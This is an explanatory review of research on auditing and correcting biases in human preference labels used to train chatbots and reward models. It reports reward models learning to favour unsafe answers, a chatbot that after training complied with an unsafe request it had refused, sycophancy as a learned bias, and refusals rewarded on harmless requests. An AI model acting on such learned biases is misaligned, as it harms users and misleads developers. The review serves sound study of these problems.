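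### Do these differences follow demographic lines?

Movva and colleagues also tested whether the average slope for each feature varied by country, age, gender, education or politics, and found 17 significant differences. The preference between paragraphs and lists varied with age, gender and education. The effect of sustainability varied with politics and country, and the effect of cultural or spiritual reflections varied with politics and education. Some differences were less expected, such as political groups differing over responses that don't discuss food.

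The published results give only p-values, so a reader can't tell which group liked a feature more, or by how much. For example, they don't show whether the overall dislike of sustainability is stronger among conservatives, or whether some group likes it. The country results should also be interpreted cautiously because the researchers removed prompts that weren't in English. Annotators in France, Italy and Brazil therefore contributed only their English conversations, which may not be typical of their conversations overall.

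The p-values are probably also too small, because the test treats every label as independent. If a few men love paragraphs and label many pairs, they can make men as a whole look different from women. By a rough calculation, if every annotator labeled 65 pairs (about the average in Community Alignment) and the slopes for paragraphs had a spread of 0.42, a test at the 5% threshold would find a difference between two identical groups about a third of the time.

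Some of the 17 differences would probably remain significant under a better test. The strongest is the political difference over cultural or spiritual reflections, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹³. Individuals vary less on that feature, so the result should stay highly significant after allowing for that variation. The gender difference over paragraphs has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, but under the same assumptions it would rise to roughly 0.02 to 0.04, which would not be significant after correcting for the number of features tested.

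Even a real difference between groups can be small compared with the differences among their members. Suppose two groups of equal size have average slopes for paragraphs that differ by 0.2, more than half the overall average. This gap would account for only 0.1² / 0.42² ≈ 6% of the variance between annotators. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the group that liked paragraphs more would have the higher slope about 64% of the time.

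Nobody can calculate the true percentage from the published results, because they don't include the size of the gaps between groups. Nor can anyone calculate it from HUMAINE, which has only about one comparison per participant. Researchers would need to estimate the group differences and the individual slopes in the same regression, using pairs labelled by people from every group.

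## How far can a summary be trusted as an explanation?

A criterion can predict the labels on thousands of pairs even though no annotator ever considered it. Such a criterion is still useful to a developer who wants to know what a reward model might learn from the labels. But a developer who plans to rewrite the annotators' instructions needs to know why the annotators chose as they did, which is much harder to establish.

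### Predicting a choice without influencing it

Suppose a strong chatbot puts headings in 80% of its responses and a weak one in 20%. Annotators ignore headings and choose the strong chatbot's response 70% of the time because it is more accurate. When only one response has headings, that response came from the strong chatbot 94% of the time. The response with headings therefore wins about 68% of those pairs, and Feedback Forensics would report an effect of about +35 points for headings. WIMHF would report nearly the same effect if both chatbots wrote responses of similar length, since length is the only other property it holds constant.

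Adding a term for the chatbot that wrote each response, as the style-controlled Arena ranking does, would remove this effect. This requires a dataset that records which chatbot wrote each response. Any other unmeasured property can cause the same problem.

Neither research team claims to have found causes. Movva and colleagues reply that a chatbot can still learn such correlations. That is a good answer for training, because a reward model trained on these pairs could learn to reward headings. But telling the annotators to ignore headings would change nothing, since they already do. The controlled pairs described earlier give better evidence about the annotators' reasons, because they show whether changing one property changes the annotators' choices.

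### When an AI judge fills the gaps

GPT-4o's results on AlpacaEval suggested that a language model whose preferences match the annotators' can reproduce their labels whatever the constitution contains. Findeis and colleagues say that most practical uses will fall between that case and their test with flipped labels, where the model's own preferences did not help. They also acknowledge that a constitution may be "ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete", which leaves the model room to interpret it.

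Clifford and colleagues measured how much this leeway matters. They divide the process into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles. An AI annotator then decides, for each principle and each pair, which response fits the principle better, or that the principle doesn't apply. An executor turns the constitution into one predicted label per pair. ICAI's executor is an AI judge, a language model that reads the whole constitution and picks a response, and nobody can see how it weighs the principles.

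The researchers compared this judge with executors that people can inspect. A majority vote counts the principles' votes, and a priority vote follows whichever applicable principle had the highest accuracy on the training pairs. They also trained a decision tree on the votes, as well as LightGBM, a method that adds up the outputs of many small trees. They used three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six language models, which makes 18 combinations, with 30 principles in each constitution. The table gives averages on held-out pairs, including results for ICAI+, an improved way of finding principles:

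| Executor | Accuracy, ICAI | Accuracy, ICAI+ | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI | Agreement with AI judge, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

With ICAI's original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave different labels for 26.6% of pairs. The judge was right and the majority wrong in 15.2% of all pairs, and the reverse was true in 11.4%. Both used the same constitution, so for more than a quarter of pairs the label depended on how the constitution was applied as well as on its text.

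Clifford and colleagues think the judge did better because it could use its own preferences to supply missing criteria and resolve conflicts. The gap was especially large for GPT-5.4-nano on PRISM, where the judge matched 69.3% of labels and a majority vote of the same principles matched 59.0%.

Part of the judge's advantage may have simpler causes. In the researchers' published prompts, the judge gets the user's request, but the AI annotator that casts the votes gets only the two responses. The researchers also chose the 30 principles to maximise the majority vote's accuracy on the training pairs, where it reached 69.5%, so some of the fall to 60.7% is probably overfitting. Their results tables don't include the same judge with no constitution, so it is unclear how much of the 64.5% the principles contributed.

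### Three principles in conflict

Suppose a constitution has three principles. In one pair, response A gives a worked example, while response B is longer and more polite:

| Select the response that… | Accuracy on training pairs | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| gives a worked example | 75% | A |
| is more polite | 60% | B |
| is longer | 55% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two votes to one. A priority vote picks A, because the principle about worked examples has the best record.

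If the principles' errors are independent, we can combine their votes by multiplying odds. The vote for A has odds of 75 to 25, or 3. The votes for B have combined odds of 60/40 × 55/45 ≈ 1.83. The probability that the annotator chose A is therefore 3 / (3 + 1.83) ≈ 62%, so the priority vote is the better guess. But if the principles about politeness and length were each 65% accurate, their combined odds would be about 3.4, so the majority vote would be the better guess.

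If the principles about politeness and length overlap, their two votes for B are partly redundant and should count for less. The constitution doesn't include each principle's accuracy or how much the principles overlap, so an AI judge has to weigh the three principles without this information.

### Why small decision trees count badly

A decision tree checks one principle's vote at a time until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, that gives the answer. This makes it easy to read but inefficient at counting votes. When 29 principles all apply, the tree can't determine the majority until it has checked enough votes to find 15 for the same response.

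Clifford and colleagues proved that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce the majority vote of d principles exactly, when d is odd. A wins in 2^(d−1) patterns of votes. The path to a leaf that predicts A must include at least (d+1)/2 votes for A, so at most (d−1)/2 votes are still unknown and the leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns. Dividing 2^(d−1) by 2^((d−1)/2) gives the bound. For 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 leaves, while the largest training sets had 800 pairs.

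A decision tree needs only 2d + 1 leaves to represent a priority vote over d principles, or 59 for 29 principles, because it can go down the list and stop at the first principle that applies. Small trees therefore tend to learn something like a priority vote. With ICAI+ principles, the trees agreed with the priority vote on 95.5% of labels and with the majority vote on 83.7%. With the original principles, the trees were the least accurate executor on the training pairs, which suggests they were too simple rather than overfitted.

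Such a tree is too small to show many weak criteria adding up, so anyone who reads it as an account of the annotators' reasoning may wrongly conclude that they decided by one or two criteria in a fixed order. LightGBM can approximate a count and matched the majority vote's accuracy, but its many trees are much harder to read.

### Better principles with ICAI+

ICAI+ tested each candidate principle on up to 100 training pairs. In most runs, it dropped a principle if its accuracy fell below 55%, and it also dropped principles that rarely applied. If accuracy was between 55% and 65%, the discoverer received examples of the principle's correct and incorrect votes and rewrote it, often adding an exception. Majority votes of ten rewritten principles were more accurate than those of ten that had passed without rewriting.

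The new principles apply far more often. Averaged over the 18 combinations, relevance on held-out pairs rose from about 17% to 50%. Their accuracy also drops less between training and held-out pairs. The original principles' average accuracy fell from about 72% to 60%, while that of ICAI+ fell from 66% to 62%.

In an extreme case, the median principle in DeepSeek V3.1's original constitution for AlpacaEval applied to about two of the 520 training pairs and matched the label every time. At least half of the principles applied to none of the held-out pairs. A reader who saw only the training accuracy would have thought these principles nearly perfect.

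With ICAI+, the AI judge was only 0.9 points more accurate than the majority vote, so a developer can use the vote, which anyone can check, and lose very little accuracy. But the judge and the vote still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those. (The paper's abstract gives slightly higher accuracy figures for both than its results table.)

The improved principles can also be less informative. Under one of them, the better response has "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This could justify almost any choice between a short answer and a long one. Such a principle may predict labels well, but it would not help a developer find an unintended criterion. Reading thirty improved principles also takes much longer than reading ICAI's usual five.

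### Do two models apply a principle the same way?

To test this, Clifford and colleagues took ten principles from each of the six discoverers and had all six models apply them to the same pairs. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought it did, they picked the same response 72.2% of the time. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0%, but that is the average for ICAI+ principles. The 15 comparisons between models for the original principles average 72.2%.)

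When the same model applied the principles again, it agreed with its first answers 87.0% of the time on whether a principle applied and 80.5% of the time on which response the principle favoured. The second figure is surprisingly low, since the researchers used a temperature of 0, which should make a model mostly repeat itself. Rerunning a single model produces about 70% as much disagreement as switching to another one. Clifford and colleagues emphasise the rest of the disagreement between models, which they attribute to real differences in how models interpret the text.

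Those differences depend a lot on the models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1 picked the same response 79.9% of the time, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with each of the others only 65 to 67% of the time. A developer who uses a small model to save money may therefore get votes that don't match the wording of the principles.

With ICAI+, agreement on which response a principle favoured rose by less than a percentage point, and agreement on whether the principle applied fell to 80.9%. The added exceptions may partly explain this, since each one gives the models something else to interpret.

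### Different summaries that fit equally well

Clifford and colleagues also compared two constitutions for PRISM. DeepSeek V3.1's included principles about personal relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o mini's included principles about cash-flow advice, cleaning steps and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe. An AI judge matched 65.7% of held-out labels with the first constitution and 66.0% with the second. The researchers chose this example because the scores were so close, so it shows that constitutions with different principles can score almost the same, but not how often this happens.

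From the start, Findeis and colleagues described a constitution as a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data. They argue that it can still draw attention to possible problems. This is a reasonable defence of using a constitution as a list of suspicions to investigate, but it doesn't justify presenting one constitution as the annotators' reasons when a quite different one would have scored the same.

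A transparent executor can sometimes tell such constitutions apart. In a majority vote, DeepSeek's principles matched 65.2% of labels and GPT-4o mini's matched 60.8%. GPT-4o mini's score with the AI judge therefore seems to have depended more on the judge. (With 400 test pairs, some of this difference could be chance.)

But an executor, like a regression, cannot distinguish between two criteria that favour the same response in every pair. To tell them apart, the developer would have to collect new pairs in which the criteria favour different responses.

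### What written criteria miss

So far, the question has been whether a method finds the right criteria. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of people's preferences a list of criteria can capture at all. The researchers collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements from seven fields, including humour, short stories, mathematics and code. People made these judgements during ordinary activities, such as upvoting a joke or accepting a paper, so the results may not fully apply to annotators who compare chatbots' responses.

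The researchers divided the data into 42 prediction tasks and compared three kinds of predictor. The first used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. The second added criteria written in words, which a language model scored for each text. Four automated methods, including the one WIMHF is based on, proposed these criteria. The third, the full model, was a language model trained on the texts and their outcomes.

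They measured how much the checks and written criteria captured by comparing their AUC with the full model's:

share captured = (AUC of criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full model's improvement over the chance level of 0.5 (0.165 / 0.292). By field, they captured at least 85% in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. They captured the most when experts had picked winners from a pool and the least when the public had voted. A summary of Reddit comparisons might therefore leave out more than a summary of experts' labels.

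A longer search for criteria might have captured more. To estimate how much, the researchers used a method that biologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet found:

remaining gain ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ)

G is the improvement in AUC from the latest round of searching, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the round raised AUC by 0.004 and 20% of its proposals were new, further searching should add at most 0.001. For short stories, AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. The estimate assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first, so it could be too low if they missed a rare but very useful one.

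Another of their experiments suggests that most of what the criteria missed can be put into words. A language model that was not given the upvote counts wrote a 60-word description of each story. A predictor trained on these descriptions reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the full stories, so the descriptions recovered 77% of the full text's advantage over the criteria. The main limit may therefore be that one fixed list is used for every story, which is also how ICAI and WIMHF summarise a dataset.

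Part of the gap between the criteria and the full model for stories may reflect when the stories were posted rather than taste. Accounting for posting time reduced the gap from 0.097 to 0.037 in one analysis and by about 30% in another. The researchers don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that people share but can't state.

Spangher and colleagues also cite studies of assessors who judged a piece of work as a whole, then used explicit criteria to justify the verdict. Annotators may do the same, in which case their written explanations would be weak evidence of how they decided. People can also apply written rules inconsistently. In other research that Spangher and colleagues cite, food-safety inspectors who applied the same code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

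### Why some descriptions don't match their features

Spangher and colleagues also tried to name what their full model had learned. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its internal activity for 7,008 stories and found 194 features related to what the criteria had missed. A language model described the twelve strongest, and another scored every story against each description. Fidelity, measured here as a rank correlation, was between 0.00 and 0.11 for eleven of the descriptions and 0.24 for the other.

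One description, "domestic subversion via intimate voice", sounds perceptive, and a reader without the fidelity scores might well have believed it. But adding the descriptions to the list of criteria hardly improved predictions. The researchers conclude only that the language model failed to name the features. The result doesn't support a stronger conclusion, because someone else might describe them better.

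WIMHF's descriptions had an average fidelity of 0.33, higher than those of Spangher and colleagues, and several differences between the studies could explain the gap. WIMHF's features come from differences between two responses to the same prompt, whereas Spangher and colleagues took theirs from a model trained to predict upvotes for single stories. The source of the features probably explains part of the gap, since Wedgwood and colleagues also found that features from networks trained on labels were much harder to describe.

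Spangher and colleagues also chose features that tracked what a long list of criteria did not cover. Properties that are easy to name were likely already on that list, so the features they chose were probably harder than average to describe.

WIMHF also keeps the best of five descriptions and tests it on pairs in which the feature is active, whereas the other study tested its descriptions on all the stories. The two sets of fidelity scores are therefore not on the same scale. A fair comparison would use the same model to write the descriptions and the same test to score them. Still, eleven of these twelve descriptions score well below even WIMHF's lenient pass mark of about 0.18.

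### What an auditor should check

Before looking for principles, an auditor should hold out some pairs, keeping all pairs with the same prompt on the same side of the split. With 400 held-out pairs, the accuracy of a whole constitution has a margin of error of about five percentage points. A principle that applies to 10% of them has 40 relevant pairs and a margin of about 15 points. Checking a principle that rarely applies therefore takes a much larger held-out set.

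The auditor can then plant a bias in a copy of the dataset by choosing a harmless property that a language model would be unlikely to guess, changing the labels so that responses with it usually win, and running the whole method again. Repeating the test with rarer properties and weaker preferences roughly shows the smallest bias the method can find. Spangher and colleagues ran a similar test. They added a footnote mark to 55% of successful jokes and 15% of the others, and their checks detected it.

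The opposite test shuffles the labels, so anything the method finds is due to chance. Spangher and colleagues used a related control when they wrote new criteria from texts on which the full model had done better than the existing criteria. Criteria written from a random division of the texts changed the predictions by about as much, so the new criteria had added nothing useful.

A second language model should apply the same principles to the same pairs, and the first model should apply them again. If the two models disagree much more than the first model disagrees with itself, the principles are probably worded too vaguely, or one of the models is too weak for the task. Agreement is less conclusive, because both models can misinterpret a principle in the same way.

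The auditor should predict the labels with a majority vote or a weighted sum as well as with an AI judge, and should also run the judge without a constitution. If the judge does equally well without one, its accuracy is not evidence for the principles. Clifford and colleagues suggest flagging pairs whose predicted label depends on which executor or AI annotator is used, so that people can examine them.

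Scores are not a substitute for reading the pairs. Spangher and colleagues turned 89 descriptions into measurements and checked each one by hand on eight texts that supposedly had the property and six that supposedly lacked it. Only 47 passed, which required that at least six of the eight had the property and no more than one of the six did. One that failed was meant to identify jokes that regular readers would find low-effort or overused, but it matched 99% of all jokes. The AI judge received one joke at a time, so it had no information about which jokes those readers had already heard.

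Eight examples are enough for a first look, but a measurement that is right half the time still has about a 14% chance of getting at least six of them right. An auditor should read more pairs before recommending an expensive change, including some where the criterion predicted the wrong response. If annotators usually choose the longer response, for instance, the pairs where they rejected it may show that they were looking for something else.

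## What can be done once a bias is found?

A developer who has confirmed that annotators used an unwanted criterion can change the labels, add new pairs, or alter how a model learns from the existing ones. Most of these repairs replace the annotators' judgement with the developer's, and some have created new biases while removing old ones.

### Flipping the labels

Movva and colleagues tried the simplest repair on Chatbot Arena, where voters had favoured unsafe answers over refusals. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs where WIMHF's refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the edited data and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

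Without any flipped labels, the reward model was right 8.9% of the time. A model that had learned nothing about safety would score about 25%, so this one had evidently learned to favour unsafe responses. Flipping 1,000 labels raised the score to 46.2%, an improvement of 37 percentage points that the paper's abstract gives as "+37%". Accuracy on the rest of the test, which includes mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

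The two Arena releases used in this experiment contain roughly 240,000 votes before filtering, so changing a small number of labels had a large effect. The repaired model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

A flipped label records that a voter preferred the refusal, when the voter had preferred the other response. Deleting the pair would be milder, because the model would learn nothing from it. The experiment compares flipping only with leaving the labels alone, so it doesn't show whether deletion would have been enough.

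Movva and colleagues also selected the pairs by feature strength, without judging each request separately. One of the pairs where the feature is strongest involves a cartoon script about a character's indigestion, and many developers wouldn't want a model to learn that it's better to refuse to write it. If followed literally, the procedure also reverses the label on any selected pair where voters had already chosen the refusal. Marking the refusal as the winner in every selected pair would avoid this.

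A reward model that favoured every refusal could score well on tests of harmful requests, so the developer should also test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Adding counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues created new pairs to counter each bias and kept the existing labels unchanged. They started with pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response had a given property, such as jargon. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected response to add the property, and the researchers labelled the original chosen response as better than the rewrite. This label seems fair, since annotators who had rejected a response without jargon would probably also have rejected it with jargon.

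The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each property and used them to fine-tune the reward models they had tested earlier. For jargon and structure, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

On average, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the property fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The results varied a lot between properties:

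| Property | Change in how often models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 points | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

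Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The models also chose longer responses less often, but they didn't learn when a longer response was better, so their agreement with people hardly improved. If all the changed choices went from the longer response to the shorter one, about 60% corrected an error and the rest introduced one.

The models had needed little correction for structure and sycophancy, so further training against these properties moved them away from people's preferences. A developer should therefore measure what people prefer before penalising a property. Training on the new pairs can't teach a model when people want the property, because the response with it always loses.

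Training on the length, jargon and vagueness pairs together worked nearly as well as training on each set separately. The models then chose the version with more jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate. The rate at which they chose the longer version fell to 45.2%, which closed a little over half of the gap with people. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%.

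These results may somewhat overstate the improvement. GPT-4o followed the same rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so the reward models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon. Testing them on ordinary responses that contain jargon would show how much of the improvement carries over.

### Estimating the bias during training

Direct preference optimisation treats every choice as evidence of quality. Ferrara and colleagues changed its formula so that an estimated bias can account for part of the choice. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), minimises:

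−log σ(u + b), where b = θ · (a_chosen − a_rejected)

Here u is the chosen response's DPO score minus the rejected response's. The developer names an attribute, such as being long, and a is 1 for a response that has it and 0 for one that doesn't. The method estimates θ, the annotators' bias towards the attribute, while it trains the chatbot. If θ is zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

Suppose θ is 0.8 and the chatbot currently scores a long response and a short one equally. Ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 in the next update, whichever response won. BA-DPO gives it a weight of σ(−0.8) ≈ 0.31 if the long response won and σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69 if the short one did. The chatbot therefore learns less from a long response's win, which the bias helps to explain, than from a short one's. If both responses are long or both are short, the weight is the same as in ordinary DPO.

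The pooled version estimates one θ for everyone and doesn't need annotator identifiers. A second version estimates a shared average plus each annotator's deviation from it. The two versions produced nearly identical chatbots, because a chatbot has no information about which annotator will judge its response and can only learn the shared part of the bias. The individual estimates are still useful for finding annotators with unusual preferences, though Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating these estimates as personal data.

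Since the labels can't be used to separate a shared bias from quality, BA-DPO by default keeps the attribute about as common as it was before preference training. A developer who thinks the original rate was already biased can set a different target. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative, and a more precise estimate of θ wouldn't change that.

#### The planted bias

The researchers first tested BA-DPO with the simulated annotators described earlier. They signed responses from a public dataset with names, and the annotators on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Before preference training, the chatbots used each group of names about equally often. After ordinary DPO, the probability of a favoured name rose to between 96 and 99%. BA-DPO removed 81 to 95% of that increase, with no measured loss of quality.

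The correction removed the least bias where the annotators disagreed. Unlike the rest, 20 annotators leaned against the names associated with Black people, and their votes partly cancelled out the others' in the estimate of θ. The smaller of two chatbots still used those names about 60% of the time.

#### MultiPref's annotators

For a test with real annotators, Ferrara and colleagues used 30,847 judgements on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref. They counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The table compares BA-DPO with two methods designed to correct length bias (R-DPO and SamPO) and one designed for disagreement between groups of annotators (Group-DRO). The chatbots had 0.5 and 8 billion parameters:

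| Method | Average tokens, 0.5B | Average tokens, 8B | Held-out gap, 0.5B | Held-out gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | 310 | – | – |
| Ordinary DPO | 385 | 378 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 344 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| BA-DPO, with individual deviations | 335 | 347 | 0.001 | 0.046 |
| R-DPO | 311 | 317 | −0.040 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 | 0.088 | 0.061 |
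| Group-DRO | 390 | 381 | 0.122 | 0.097 |

BA-DPO removed about half of the extra length that ordinary DPO had added. A second measure, the held-out gap, is how much more accurately a chatbot's DPO scores predict labels on pairs that differ in length than on other pairs. A large positive gap suggests that the chatbot has learned to use length to predict what annotators like. Group-DRO reduced neither the extra length nor the gap, because it gives more weight to the annotators whose choices the model fits worst, and most of them shared the preference for length.

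R-DPO removed more of the extra length, but Ferrara and colleagues argue from its negative gap that it reversed the bias, making the chatbot prefer shorter responses. However, a model with no preference about length can also have a negative gap. Suppose one response in every pair is better by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, the longer response is better half the time, and annotators add one point to the longer response. A model that judged only quality would match about 73% of labels when the lengths were similar. When they differed, it would match 88% if the longer response was better and 50% if the shorter one was, or 69% on average. Its gap would be 69% minus 73%, or −0.04, the same as R-DPO's.

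The effect on quality is also uncertain. A separate reward model scored the larger chatbot's responses 6.5 after ordinary DPO and 6.1 after BA-DPO, but it tended to give longer answers higher scores. The lower score could therefore reflect a real loss of quality or the same length bias in the reward model.

Correcting one attribute can also strengthen another. At its published strength, which is higher than the setting used in the table, R-DPO shortened the smaller chatbot's answers to 138 tokens, but the rate of Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. BA-DPO can correct several attributes at once, but only those that the developer names and a program can detect in each response. In the test with planted names, correcting only one of the two biases left the other in place and made the first correction less effective. Summaries from ICAI or WIMHF could help developers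 choose which attributes to correct.

### Blocking what the data would teach

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that appear only in certain parts of a dataset, then tested several ways to stop a chatbot from learning them. They started with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a chatbot's internal activity as a set of features, and grouped the features that tend to be active together. For example, one group might represent refusals and another religious language.

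They then sorted preference pairs by the feature groups active in either response, without considering which response had won. This puts two pairs about the same subject together even if the annotators made opposite choices. For each set of pairs and each group of features, they calculated:

Δ = average difference inside the set − average difference outside it

The difference for a pair is positive if the features appear more in the chosen response and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. If it averages 0.30 among pairs about medicine and 0.20 among the other pairs, Δ is 0.10. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because chosen responses may be longer and activate more features of every kind. The researchers kept a result only if Δ had the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model described what the features had in common.

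Another version groups pairs by their prompts. This can show whether a dataset rewards refusals only for dangerous requests or also for ordinary requests for advice, a difference that an overall effect for refusals would hide.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by training a chatbot on Dolci, a public preference dataset, and comparing its responses before and after. The first version's predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much different feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). The prompt-based version explained 58%, perhaps because many of its groups covered only about 0.1% of the data. These checks used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions could be less accurate for conversations quite different from those in the dataset.

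The analysis had indicated that training would change the chatbot's refusals, and the chatbot did score lower on safety after training. In one example, it mostly complied with an unsafe request that it had previously refused, though it added disclaimers. It also became more likely to accept speculative claims about physics and to include links in its answers on sensitive subjects.

The researchers describe four ways to keep a chatbot from learning an unwanted property:

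- Filtering removes the examples, or just the words, that display the property.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the property from the reward, as in r′ = r − λs, where s measures the property and λ sets the strength of the correction.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the property. The chatbot can then attribute the property to that instruction, which the developers remove afterwards.
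- Activation steering pushes the chatbot's internal state towards the property during training, so that the labels give it less reason to change in that direction. The developers then stop pushing.

The last two encourage the property during training. Although this seems backwards, a chatbot that already writes cheerfully because of an instruction has less to gain from becoming cheerful in general.

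To test these methods, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and frequent mentions of goblins in 5% of the training prompts. The goblin data led the chatbot to mention goblins in half of its responses on one set of tasks. All four methods reduced the planted traits, though filtering individual words worked less well for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which can affect a whole response.

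The researchers also tried to undo the heavier formatting that a chatbot learned from Dolci. Word-level filtering and reward shaping most consistently brought formatting back to its earlier level and generally preserved accuracy. This fits the results on planted traits, since bold text and emojis are easy to locate and remove. But the earlier level isn't necessarily the right one, because many people like some formatting. The results also depended on how the researchers detected formatting, and some corrections went too far.

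### Recomputing a leaderboard

Movva and colleagues used the same 1,000 flipped votes to recalculate Arena scores. Of 30 chatbots, 16 gained or lost at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed Gemini 1.5 Pro by gaining 112 points, enough to raise a chatbot's chance of beating a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer, higher-ranked chatbots tended to lose more points, which suggests that they refused fewer requests.

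These changes are surprisingly large for 1,000 flipped votes. Even if filtering removed three-quarters of the 240,000 votes, the flips would affect less than 2% of the rest. For a chatbot that wins about half its comparisons, a 50-point move would usually require about 7% of its results to change. This could happen if few votes compare the older chatbots with the newer ones, because a few flips could then shift the scores of a whole group. Someone should repeat the calculation before anyone relies on the new ranking.

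A recalculated ranking also no longer measures what visitors preferred. A leaderboard could instead keep every vote and adjust for refusals the way style control adjusts for length. Publishing both the original and adjusted rankings would show readers how much the adjustment changes the results.

### Adapting to individual tastes

Some criteria reflect differences in taste and don't need to be removed. Movva and colleagues tested whether a model could better predict an annotator's choices by learning that person's preference between paragraphs and lists, the feature on which Community Alignment's annotators disagreed most.

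They first estimated average preferences from annotators with relatively few labels. For each of the other annotators, they used between one and 16 conversations to adjust only the slope for paragraphs. They pulled each personal estimate towards the average to keep a few unusual choices from having too much influence.

For example, the average slope for paragraphs is −0.37, and individuals' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.42. Suppose the slope estimated from one annotator's conversations is +0.50, with a standard error of 0.60. That estimate gets a weight of 0.42² / (0.42² + 0.60²) ≈ 0.33, so the combined estimate is −0.37 + 0.33 × (0.50 + 0.37) ≈ −0.08. The model would treat this person as nearly indifferent to paragraphs until more conversations showed a clear liking for them.

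With 16 conversations per person, AUC on new conversations improved by up to 1.1%. The feature is active in only about 16% of pairs, so a large overall improvement was unlikely. When only a few conversations were available, the researchers got better results by choosing those with the clearest contrast between paragraphs and lists.

Adapting to all of a person's preferences might make predictions of their choices more accurate, but it could also mean they get only answers that match their politics. Annotators were also divided over sustainability and spiritual reflections, and a developer may reasonably adjust the format for each person without adjusting those. Even the Community Alignment dataset had too few labels per person to adjust many features reliably at once.

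### Collecting the next set of labels

Collecting new labels costs more than editing old ones, but it lets annotators answer a question the developer would otherwise have to answer for them. For example, the developer can commission pairs in which the shorter response is more accurate, or add prompts where environmental advice is relevant. The developer can then use WIMHF to check whether the pairs differ as intended before annotators see them.

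#### Asking for reasons

Developers can also ask annotators to explain their choices, as Community Alignment did for some comparisons. The explanations can suggest criteria to test, but they aren't always accurate. One annotator praised a response for making clear that the design program Sketch was made for iOS, when the response had said macOS.

In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several judgements of each pair of responses, with explanations. They then trained it to favour judgements that picked the annotator's choice over those that didn't. On text-writing tasks, the trained model matched 72.4% of held-out labels, compared with 69.4% for a conventional reward model. On mathematics and code, the two differed by less than a percentage point.

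Ye and colleagues argue that training a model to give reasons makes it less likely to absorb biases in the labels, and they report supporting evidence from an experiment with artificial biases. However, their selection method checks only the final choice. An explanation that cites accuracy can count as a good example even if the annotator chose by length, so these explanations aren't a record of the annotators' reasons.

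#### Recording how each label was made

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a system that stores the steps behind each safety label. A language model answers fixed questions about the prompt and response, such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the response is a refusal. Eight written rules turn those answers into one of five verdicts, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The system labels the response with the better verdict as preferred, and gives no label if the verdicts tie or no rule applies.

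Anyone can recompute a label from the stored answers and rules without running the language model again. If a label looks wrong, they can see whether the model misread the prompt or a rule gave a bad result. But the record doesn't prove that the model's answers were correct. In a test on 200 prompts, the model produced usable answers for 192. The other eight were all self-harm prompts marked as harmful, so missing labels could be concentrated among the prompts where they matter most.

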